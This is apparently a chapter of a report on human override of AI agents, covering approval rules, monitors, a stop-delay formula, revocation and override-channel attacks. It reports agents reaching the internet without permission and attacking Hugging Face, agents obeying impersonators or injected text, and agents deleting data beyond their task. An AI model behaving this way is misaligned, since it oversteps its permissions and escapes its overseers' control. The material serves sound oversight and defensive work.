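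Zhu and colleagues first tested 37 cases built from 20 invented business scenarios, each with hidden facts about what had happened. They compared five policies: stopping at once, the planner, and three simpler sets of rules that used the same safety check. The planner and the three simpler policies each certified 28 cases, and none introduced a new violation, while stopping at once certified two. The planner incurred slightly lower simulated fees than the next cheapest policy, but its decisions took about 9.5 seconds in total, compared with at most 0.14 seconds for each simpler policy.

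Nine cases stayed unresolved under each of the four active policies. Three of these came from a scenario with no way to query the service. In one of them, the action had succeeded, but the program could not confirm this from the available evidence, so it was right not to certify success.

The second experiment ran two language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on the 29 cases that Zhu and colleagues had not used in an earlier pilot, which made 58 pairs of runs. In each pair, the model received only the evidence in one run and also received the planner's recommended next action in the other. The safety check screened every action in both runs.

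| Result | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs certified complete | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Runs handed to a person | 0 | 4 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The recommendation helped in 21 pairs, which came from eight of the 19 scenario types, and never turned a success into a failure. The check probably matters more than the advice, because these models proposed many harmful repeats or compensations that they would have attempted without the check.

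The results depend on the program having a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including how it would respond to later attempts. A real caterer supplies no such list, and if the true state is missing from the program's list, the program may certify something false. The experiment involved no real services. The models received advice only from the planner, so simpler rules might have helped them just as much.

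### Finishing the conference example

The operator starts with the catering order, whose reference is in the log. The caterer's system shows that the caterer accepted the order for $2,500. The operator cancels it at no charge, because the event is still months away, and files the confirmation. If the caterer had been unable to confirm whether the order existed, the log entry would have stayed open and the accounts department would have checked any invoice against it.

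The emails need a correction, which a member of staff writes and approves. It explains that the invitation went out by mistake and asks anyone who has booked travel to get in touch. The operator sends it only after deciding that the conference will not go ahead, since nobody can recall the correction either. The mailing program records each of the 120 addresses as it goes, so that restarting after a crash doesn't send anyone the correction twice.

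Suppose the compensation service reaches the 120 customer records later than in the earlier version of the example, after staff have edited seven of them. The service restores 113 and holds the seven for review. For each one, the reviewer sees the value before the agent's change, the agent's value and the current value.

Waghmare and Sufi's file tests support holding such actions. In all eight tests in which somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit. Restoring only files that nobody had edited since the agent protected the later edit every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A program that merged the versions removed the mistake and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

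The organisation has lost some staff time and $200 on the deposit. It may also have to reimburse invitees who bought tickets. The 120 people have read an invitation to an event that isn't happening, and no procedure can undo that.

### Preventing irreversible mistakes

The harness can hold an irreversible action until the rest of the task is complete, as Atomix does with emails. But the agent then has to carry on without the result of the action, which is sometimes impossible. If the conference agent needs the invitees' replies to decide how many meals to order, it can't leave the invitations until last.

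Requiring approval lets a person judge an action before the agent takes it, but reviewing requests takes time. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main rule would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs. At a minute per request, that is almost 32 hours of work. Only 119 of the 770 successful harmless runs would have finished without a request.

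A rule limited to high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests for a human decision. But it would have flagged only nine of the 29 harmful actions that the researchers traced to attacks, while the main rule would have flagged all 29. Nobody answered the requests, so the study could not measure how often people would have decided correctly.

Some changes can be undone if a copy is saved first, so they no longer need approval. In the same recordings, saving copies removed only one approval request from the harmless runs, because it applied only to certain additions to files.

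A built-in delay requires less attention. The harness might hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes, during which anyone authorized can withdraw it. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it also delays every correct email by ten minutes.

The three measures work best together. The conference agent could prepare all 120 invitations, hold them until the venue is certain, ask a person to approve the text and the list once, and then wait ten minutes before sending. This might delay the invitations by a day, which hardly matters for a conference months away. An agent that warns engineers about a failing server could not work this way, because a late warning may be useless.

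## When automatic defences fail and a person must intervene

An agent that warns engineers about a failing server cannot wait for a person to approve each message, so its operator relies on automatic defences. These act in a fraction of a second at any hour, but each one can fail. A person must then decide what to do, often with little time and incomplete information.

### How automatic defences fail

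The table lists the usual automatic defences, with a mistake by the conference agent that each would miss.

| Automatic defence | What it does | A mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Refuse certain kinds of request | A permitted email that gives the wrong date |
| Sandbox | Limits the files, networks and programs the agent can reach | A wrong edit to a record the agent is allowed to change |
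| Spending and rate limits | Block payments or requests above a set amount or speed | A $4,000 deposit to the wrong venue, if the limit is $5,000 |
| Monitor | Looks for unusual activity, then raises an alarm or pauses the run | A mistake that looks like ordinary work |
| Automatic compensation | Reverses completed actions after a failure | An invitation that people have already read |

All of these mistakes are *harm the defence was not built to detect*. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, using simulated AI agents that control robots. Their control layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, and other systems that check requests in advance did equally well. But a permitted action can become unsafe if conditions change while it is under way. Their control layer detected 61.3% of these violations, while the other systems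 detected none. It cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and someone else would have to catch the remaining cases.

An agent can fail while appearing to succeed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, that wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and let in unauthorised ones. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 apps went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

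A defence can also fail by raising a *false alarm*, which means blocking or flagging legitimate work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. An operator who has dismissed dozens of false alarms that day may well dismiss a real alarm too. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more harmful actions.

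A false alarm can also hinder an emergency response. After the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from an attacker. The company completed the analysis with a downloadable model on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident.

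A *shared fault* disables several defences at once. If the conference agent's spending limit, monitor and compensation service all read the same log, a fault in the log will affect all three. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same intrusion, concludes that companies need overlapping controls that are independent of one another, including controls that protect the defences themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read credentials belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool.

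*Failed compensation* leaves the harm in place after the agent has stopped. The recovery procedure that Qin and colleagues tested worked in 90.7% of simulated cases, so it failed in about one in eleven. Sometimes the agent has destroyed what recovery required. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent instead deleted an entire section of the disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

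### The decisions that need a person

When a defence fails, someone may first have to decide whether the agent's conduct is harmful. The conference agent has changed 120 customer records. A monitor can detect that this is more than usual, but the changes might be overdue corrections. Only someone who knows the customers, or can ask them, can tell whether the changes are correct.

Sometimes every option does damage. Suppose the venue will keep $200 of a $4,000 deposit if the organisers cancel before midnight and all of it if they cancel later, but they won't know until tomorrow whether their main speaker is coming. Cancelling tonight loses the venue, while waiting risks another $3,800. The log contains the prices but not how much the organisation wants the conference.

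A stop may also interrupt a service that other people depend on. If the conference agent sends its invitations through the organisation's main mailing system, shutting it down would also delay password resets and receipts. Wang and colleagues found that the available control was often too broad for the problem. The design company Figma discovered that its Make Design tool was repeatedly copying Apple's weather app. Figma disabled the whole tool because it had no narrower control.

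A person must also decide how to repair effects that cannot be reversed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent said it could not restore the member's place. The gym could apologise, add the member to the class anyway or offer a free session, but somebody has to judge what is fair. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, so might not know whom to complain to.

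The operator's last decision is whether to restart the agent. An agent that has stopped behaving badly may only have run out of work, so before restarting it the operator needs to know what caused the problem, whether that cause is gone, and whether any repairs are still under way.

A defence can often pause the agent while people make these decisions. Without a pause, the agent continues to act while they think.

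### How many actions happen before a person can stop the agent

The delay has three parts: the time until someone detects the problem, the time they take to decide, and the time the command takes to reach the control that enforces it. If the agent takes r actions a second throughout, then

further actions = r × (detection + decision + delivery time) + requests already sent

The last term covers requests in transit to other services when the stop takes effect. Their outcomes are unknown until somebody checks.

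Suppose an agent takes five actions a second. The operator needs 60 seconds to notice a problem and 120 seconds to decide, and the command takes 10 seconds to arrive. If 12 requests are in flight, the agent takes 5 × 190 + 12 = 962 more actions. The table shows how other arrangements would change the result.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
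| The operator notices and decides | 60 s | 120 s | 10 s | 962 |
| A monitor alerts the operator | 5 s | 120 s | 10 s | 687 |
| A monitor alerts the operator, who follows a written rule | 5 s | 20 s | 10 s | 187 |
| The monitor pauses the agent itself | 5 s | 0 s | 1 s | 42 |

Most of the delay is in the decision, so a rule agreed in advance saves more time than a faster alarm. Even the automatic pause cannot recall the 12 requests already sent.

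The formula also gives the longest acceptable delay. If an organisation can tolerate 100 further actions, the whole delay must be at most (100 − 12)/5, or 17.6 seconds, which is too short for a person to investigate anything. Alternatively, the organisation can keep the original delay of 190 seconds and stay within the limit by slowing the agent to roughly one action every 2.2 seconds.

For a group of agents, r is their combined rate. If 1,200 agents each took one action a minute, together they would take 20 a second. A short task may also finish before anyone notices a mistake. At half a second per email, the conference agent sends all 120 invitations in one minute, which is how long the operator in this example needs to detect a problem.

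The formula gives every action the same weight, but a single action can do most of the damage, as the PocketOS deletion did. Wang and colleagues counted 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved agents working with high autonomy. The incidents come from public reports, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

### Which stops must be automatic

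A stop has to be automatic if the agent could do unacceptable harm before a person can respond. For most agents, that means the harness or another enforced control should halt the run at once when

- spending or the number of actions exceeds a fixed limit
- the agent starts to delete or overwrite data in bulk
- the agent tries to change its own permissions, monitor or log
- the monitor or the log stops working, since nobody would then see the next problem.

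A single irreversible action needs a control that takes effect beforehand, such as a delay or an approval, because stopping the agent afterwards cannot undo it.

Automatic stops also have a cost, which depends on how often they are wrong. The monitor discussed earlier raised nine true alarms and 100 false ones. If acting at once on a true alarm prevents $50,000 of harm, acting on all nine prevents $450,000, so stopping automatically is worthwhile if each false alarm costs less than $4,500. A pause that delays some invitations by ten minutes costs far less than that. Shutting down a payment system that serves thousands of shops could cost far more, so this monitor's alarms should not trigger a shutdown automatically.

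Automatic stops should be narrow and easy to reverse where possible. The harness might pause one run, or block its payments while letting it continue to read files. A person then checks whether the alarm was real and chooses a wider stop, a repair or a restart. If the agent runs something that must not halt suddenly, the automatic response should move it to a safe state that its developers have prepared.

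### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. The software was not an AI agent, but its operators had the same problem as an agent's operators, because it was sending orders to outside organisations faster than Knight's staff could work out why. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

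Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. Old code on that server no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 89,000 for every minute it was left running.

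From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that would block orders. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It fell behind under the heavy load, and its figures became inaccurate. The account also combined positions from several sources, which made them hard to trace.

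Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it malfunctioned, and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated the old code on those servers too, and the faulty orders multiplied.

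The team's guess was reasonable, since the trouble began the day the new code went live, but testing it on a running system made things worse. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess would have wasted time but caused no further trades. Disconnecting would also have delayed genuine customer orders and left Knight with the unwanted shares, so someone needed the authority to accept those consequences quickly.

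One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another of Knight's systems traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its others had similar weaknesses. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

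Knight's staff saw the problem at once but could not explain it. OpenAI's staff received warnings before agents from its security tests attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but decided that the warnings did not justify a stop. The dates below come from Axios, Hugging Face and OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission |
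| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face's detection system flagged an intrusion, and its team contained it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
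| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

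Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. Its detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing who was responsible, as Perez also notes.

OpenAI took four days from the public disclosure to trace the intrusion to its own agents. The companies made the connection by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and OpenAI's systems appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. During those four days, Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not end the runs, and OpenAI, which could end them, did not know that it needed to.

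On 27 June, on-call staff faced the kind of decision that automatic monitoring leaves to people. They traced the suspicious activity to agents exchanging messages, which might have looked like an oddity of the test. But an internal team had seen agents on the same message board and on the internet a month earlier, and the two observations together were more alarming than either alone. OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It connected its agents to Hugging Face 23 days after the 27 June alarm.

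The shutdown was also slow. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after it investigated the alarm of 19 July, but it took another ten days to find the last version of the model still running. This delay is delivery time in the formula, and an organisation can shorten it only by keeping an up-to-date list of where each model runs.

The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

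### Unstable approaches in aviation

A clear rule and good training do not guarantee that people will intervene. A landing approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or above its planned descent path when it reaches a set height. Airlines generally require the pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

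Pilots are well placed to decide whether to go around from an unstable approach, because they have numerical limits, a practised manoeuvre and the authority to carry it out. But they are close to finishing the task, and most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, so they may come to believe from experience that the rule is too strict. Some may be right in a particular case, since a go-around has its own risks. The 3% figure measures how often pilots follow the rule and does not show that the other 97% of decisions caused harm.

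An operator watching an agent finish a long task may be under similar pressure. Stopping the agent has an immediate, visible downside, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. If the conference agent has only ten emails left to send, it is tempting to let it finish. The harness can avoid this by pausing the agent automatically when it reaches a limit. The agent then stays paused unless the operator gives a reason to continue.

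### How well people supervise automated systems

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly, weakens any defence that depends on approval. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without proper scrutiny. A person who faces hundreds of approval requests may end up clicking "approve" on all of them.

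People also lose vigilance when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its human supervisor is to take over. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip, the system was engaged for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a lorry crossing the road. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. This fatal crash shows that repeated warnings may fail to bring a supervisor's attention back, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

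In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from the evidence that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and for both agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

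His study concerns government decisions about people, such as who should receive a benefit, not software agents. But agents may be harder to supervise, since they take many more actions and act faster. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the European Union's AI Act, finding its oversight duties poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

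The reply to this criticism is that many supervisors fail because their job is badly designed, and better roles, information and practice can help. Knight's staff were alert and watching the right account, but their screen updated late and did not show the limits. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which an agent misread an ordinary request and the user could have caught the error if the software had given them the chance.

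An organisation might do better to make one person responsible for stopping the agent and another for finishing its task. The first would then have less reason to let a doubtful run continue. They should also watch only as many agents as they can follow. The organisation can hold the stand-down drills that Homeland Security News Wire recommends. It can include some false alarms, so that staff practise deciding whether to stop an agent as well as stopping it.

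These improvements are plausible, but the cases above do not show how much they would help. Green's criticism applies most strongly to a person who must watch everything and notice whatever the software has missed, and less to someone reviewing a paused agent, who has time to check while the agent does no further harm. Organisations should therefore reserve supervisors for reviewing paused agents wherever they can, and test how well they do it.

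### What the operator needs on one screen

Operators spend much of the decision time in the formula finding out what is happening. They can decide faster if one screen shows the agent's recent and pending actions, which effects are still reversible, which stops are available, and what each stop would do.

The operator should get the list of recent actions, and the status of each, from the harness's log and the services involved, not from the model. Wang and colleagues describe a person who asked Anthropic's Cowork agent to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared before the person noticed.

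Pending actions are easy to overlook because they have not yet had any effect. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker used deceptive instructions to make a trading agent move funds. The instructions waited unseen in a queue until the agent had transferred cryptocurrency worth about $106,200.

For each completed action, the screen should show whether the organisation can still reverse it, at what cost and until when. It would list the conference agent's deposit as refundable, minus $200, until the venue's deadline. It would list the emails as irreversible, so the operator doesn't spend time trying to recall them.

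The available stop options need the most explanation, because the operator can't tell from their names what each will leave running. For the conference agent, the screen might show the following while the catering order is unconfirmed and the hotel job is still queued.

| Available stop | What it prevents | What may still happen | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | New actions by the agent | The hotel booking and the catering order | The agent can continue later |
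| Cancel, with a 20-second limit | New actions, and the hotel booking if clean-up succeeds | The catering order | The run ends, and somebody must finish the task |
| Kill the harness | New actions, at once | The hotel booking and the catering order | No clean-up, and the caterer's reply may go unrecorded |
| Revoke the payment key | New payments by every program that uses the key | Emails, record changes and payments already accepted | Other work that uses the key stops too |

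Here the operator would probably cancel, unless the agent were compromised.

Knight's experience with its monitoring tool suggests that the operator's screen should also show how old its information is and put each limit beside the current figure, such as "$6,500 of $10,000 spent", so that the operator doesn't have to remember the limit. A figure that is three minutes old may look reassuring even though an agent taking five actions a second has taken another 900 since then.

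## How the override channel itself can fail or be misused

When the operator chooses one of the stops on that screen, the override channel still has to carry the command to the controls that enforce it. The table divides this process into six stages.

| Stage | What has to be right | What could go wrong with the conference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The command comes from the person it names | A stranger sends a stop under the operator's name |
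| Authority | That person may give this command | A temporary worker who may only pause the agent orders refunds |
| Delivery | The command reaches every control | One tool gateway never receives the stop |
| Scope | The command names the right runs | The stop also ends the workshop run |
| Execution | The controls carry the command out | The program that should stop the run has crashed |
| Confirmation | The evidence shows that all activity has ended | The screen shows "stopped" while the hotel job waits in its queue |

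Researchers have tested parts of this process, mainly identity, delivery and confirmation. The advice below on permissions, refunds and leases is based on engineering reasoning and experience with other machines, and has had little testing on agents.

### An agent that obeyed a stranger

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break a group of agents that ran on OpenClaw, the software that had deleted Yue's emails. Each agent had its own virtual machine, files and email account, and people gave it instructions through Discord, a messaging service.

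One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. When another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, it refused and referred the request to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because every Discord account also has a fixed user ID, and Ash detected that the ID was not Chris's.

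The researcher then opened a private channel under the false name. There, the agent could not see the earlier conversation or its warnings about this person, and it accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof that the researcher was its owner. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. It also changed its name and handed over administrative access. The case summary lists a system shutdown among the orders the agent obeyed, but the screenshot caption mentions only that it began preparing one.

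This was one attack on one agent, which could rewrite its own instructions, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. It does show the danger of letting a model decide who its owner is. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but other services may not offer a stable ID, and the model would still do the checking. The harness could instead compare the IDs in ordinary code, which would give the same result in a new channel as in an old one.

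### Signed commands and replay

A stronger check uses a digital signature. The operator's device signs each command with a private key, and the receiving program checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone changes the command on the way, even by one digit, the check fails. A signed stop should contain

- the action, and the run it applies to
- the identity of the sender
- a number that no other command has
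- the time of sending and the time at which the command expires.

The last two items protect against replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine command and sends it again. Without them, an attacker who copied Monday's command to stop the conference agent could stop it again every morning, because the signature would still be valid. The receiver therefore rejects any command that has expired or whose number it has already processed. If commands expire after two minutes, the receiver needs to store each number for only two minutes, but it should keep the list on disk so that a restart doesn't erase it and let a recent copy through.

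If a network fault delays a genuine stop command for, say, three minutes, a short expiry might make the command invalid before it arrives. The operator's software should therefore keep sending fresh commands until it gets confirmation, since stopping the same run twice does no harm.

Replaying an old "resume" command is more dangerous because it could restart an agent that the operator has since paused again. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, address a similar problem by numbering permission changes in sequence. Their gateways reject any change older than the one they already hold.

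Standards for such commands are emerging. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let a login service send another service a verifiable order, such as "Unauthorize", to end an account's session there.

A valid signature shows which key signed a command, but the receiver must still check whether the key's holder is allowed to give that command for the particular action and run. Fixed rules are better for this check than the agent's own judgement. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used such rules in a simulated control room, where the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant determined the approval needed, whatever the agents called the action.

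### Why a stop should not be text that the model reads

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard notice that a database or web server can include in its replies to an agent. An agent that receives a notice marked "halt" should stop even if its task is unfinished, do only what is needed to leave things in a safe state, and report to its operator. The notice lets a database owner address an agent they cannot otherwise control, but it works only if the model cooperates.

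If an operator relies on written stop notices, the model may ignore a genuine notice or obey a forged one. Anyone who controls what the agent reads might be able to halt it, as with the web-page text in KILLBENCH. Training the model to obey stop notices more reliably would also make forged notices more effective, unless something outside the model checks where the notices came from.

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how orders in text can spread. A researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with special rules. The rules for one holiday told Ash to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to persuade them to. After the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to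 other agents without being asked.

The harness should therefore receive stop commands by a separate route and enforce them before the model reads about them. The harness can tell the model afterwards, for example so that a paused agent's notes explain the gap. If the agent finds a halt notice on a website, the harness can treat it as a report for the operator to investigate. The harness might also pause the run, if the organisation accepts that any website could then delay it.

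### A stop that arrives without taking effect

A command can arrive and still fail to stop anything. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight tool gateways, each with its own copy of an agent's permissions. When an identity server revoked the agent's access, it sent a signed notice to two receivers, which each passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

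That receiver acknowledged the notice and stored it, so the delivery looked successful, but its four gateways still held the old permissions. The researchers sent 225 calls that would each write a file or a database record, and 112 of them (49.78%) took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. With normal delivery, no calls took effect. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways beforehand, so the percentage reflects their design and does not estimate how often real revocations fail.

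In another test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini worked through ten tasks and chose its own calls. When the revocation notice was delivered normally, the agent made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateway refused them all. When the notice stopped at the receivers, 344 later calls went through, and 145 of them changed something.

Liu and colleagues also prove that receivers' records alone can never show whether a stop worked. In one case, both receivers store the notice and every gateway applies it. In another, both receivers store the notice, but one gateway doesn't apply it and a payment goes through. The receivers' records are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only those records will be wrong in the second case if they conclude that the stop worked, and can never confirm a successful stop if they refuse to conclude it.

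The researchers count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no forbidden change during a set period. They compared this rule with simpler ones in eight cases drawn from their fault tests. Counting a revocation as complete once the receivers had stored it gave seven false reports of completion, and relying on the gateways' confirmations alone gave five. The full check gave none, but it covers only the listed gateways and the set period.

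An operator's screen could show separately that a stop command was sent, that it was received, that seven of eight gateways have applied it, and that there have been no new effects for five minutes. If a payment got through before the last gateway confirmed, the screen should keep showing it, because the late confirmation did not prevent it.

An agent's access is harder to revoke once the agent has delegated it. Some credentials let an agent create a narrower credential for a sub-agent without contacting the service that issued the original, and the sub-agent can do the same for another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved, because there is no clear mechanism for immediately revoking every credential already passed on.

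### Mistaken, malicious and over-broad stops

Stopping an agent that is working properly can be a form of denial of service, which means preventing people from using a system they are entitled to use. For example, someone who wanted to ruin the conference could stop the agent every time it tried to confirm the venue.

An attacker may not even need a stop command. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and dismissed each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash made larger and larger concessions, until it agreed to leave the server and refused to help other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it would no longer respond, but it had no way to halt its own processing and kept replying. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it agreed at once.

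Honest mistakes can have the same effect. An operator in a hurry may pick the wrong run from a list of similar names. The screen should show the task's name and the number of runs that will end before the stop is carried out. An operator who means to stop one agent will probably notice if the screen shows "400 runs". But the warning should take only a second to read, since every extra step delays genuine stops.

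Sometimes the only control available affects more people than intended. Perez describes a US government order of 12 June 2026 requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

Shared workers cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one sub-agent prints badges for both the conference and the workshop. Killing it would disrupt the workshop, but leaving it running might let it continue conference work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose recording every source of authority that would be enough to justify each piece of work. Under their proposal, the sub-agent may continue only after the system explicitly moves it to the workshop's authority, and the system must still account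 for any conference jobs already sent out.

The organisation should also watch for repeated stops. Limiting how often a person may stop an agent would be risky, because the limit could block a genuine stop. It is safer to accept every stop, alert the security team after, say, the third, and have someone check the sender's account.

### Forged compensation and insiders

Compensation commands can move money, which makes them attractive to thieves. Suppose a shop uses an agent to process orders, and the shop's compensation service refunds any order the agent abandons. A customer who can forge a cancellation might get a refund and keep the goods.

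Checking that each refund matches a real payment would not prevent this, because the payments are real. The service also needs proof that an authorised person or a genuine failure ended the order, and it should check whether the goods have left the warehouse. It should send refunds only to the account that paid, whatever account the command names, and stop for approval once the day's refunds pass a set total. The conference needs the same safeguards, because a forged compensation command could make the organisers lose $200 and their venue even if the refund went to the right account.

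Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a request on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit, and the action would go ahead before anyone looked at it on Monday. They recommend rejecting unanswered requests or passing them to someone else. Their paper is a catalogue of possible threats, not attacks they tested, and was compiled with the help of generative AI. The advice is sound for refunds and restarts, but it needs care with pauses, because a paused agent should stay paused if nobody answers a question about it.

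An insider, such as an employee with a valid key, can pass every identity and signature check. They might stop a rival team's agent, approve refunds for a friend or restart an agent that colleagues had stopped for good reason. Requiring a second person to approve the most damaging commands makes this harder, as does keeping a command log that operators can't edit. The organisation should also remove a person's access on the day they change jobs. Changing the override channel should require more approval than using it, because an insider who can rewrite the list of operators can get round every other rule.

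An insider can also do harm by refusing to stop an agent. This is one reason to let many people pause it.

### Triton and the safety layer as a target

Many industrial plants have a safety system that is separate from the computers that run the process. It monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the process down if they become dangerous. In 2017, attackers got into such a system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later named Triton, built to interfere with it. That December, the security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that some of the safety controllers had gone into a safe state during the attack and shut down the process. The shutdown prompted the investigation that uncovered the malware.

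An attacker who controls a safety layer, such as an agent's override channel, can cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Preventing a necessary shutdown is worse, because operators who don't know the protection is gone may take risks they would otherwise avoid. An unexplained stop may also be the first sign of an intrusion, so the operator should find its cause before restarting the agent.

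AI systems may speed up attacks on industrial controls. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models met all eight attack objectives in a test by the consultancy Booz Allen on a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant. One model took over the operators' displays and found that it could show false readings while sending real commands to the equipment. In one run, a model got from the network's outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The test used an isolated network, and the models waited for human approval before any physical action, so the results do not indicate how often such attacks would succeed against working plants.

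### A channel that depends on the agent

The override channel can also fail without an attacker if it relies on something the agent can break. If the stop button is in the organisation's chat program and the conference agent floods that program with messages, the stop command may wait behind them. The operator's control panel might need the same login server as the agent, or the script that kills the process might be on the disk that the agent is deleting. A test run while the agent is behaving normally would not reveal these problems.

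The stop controls should therefore run on separate systems, with their own accounts and, ideally, their own network connection. The screen that confirms the stop should also get its information from something other than the harness, which may be compromised.

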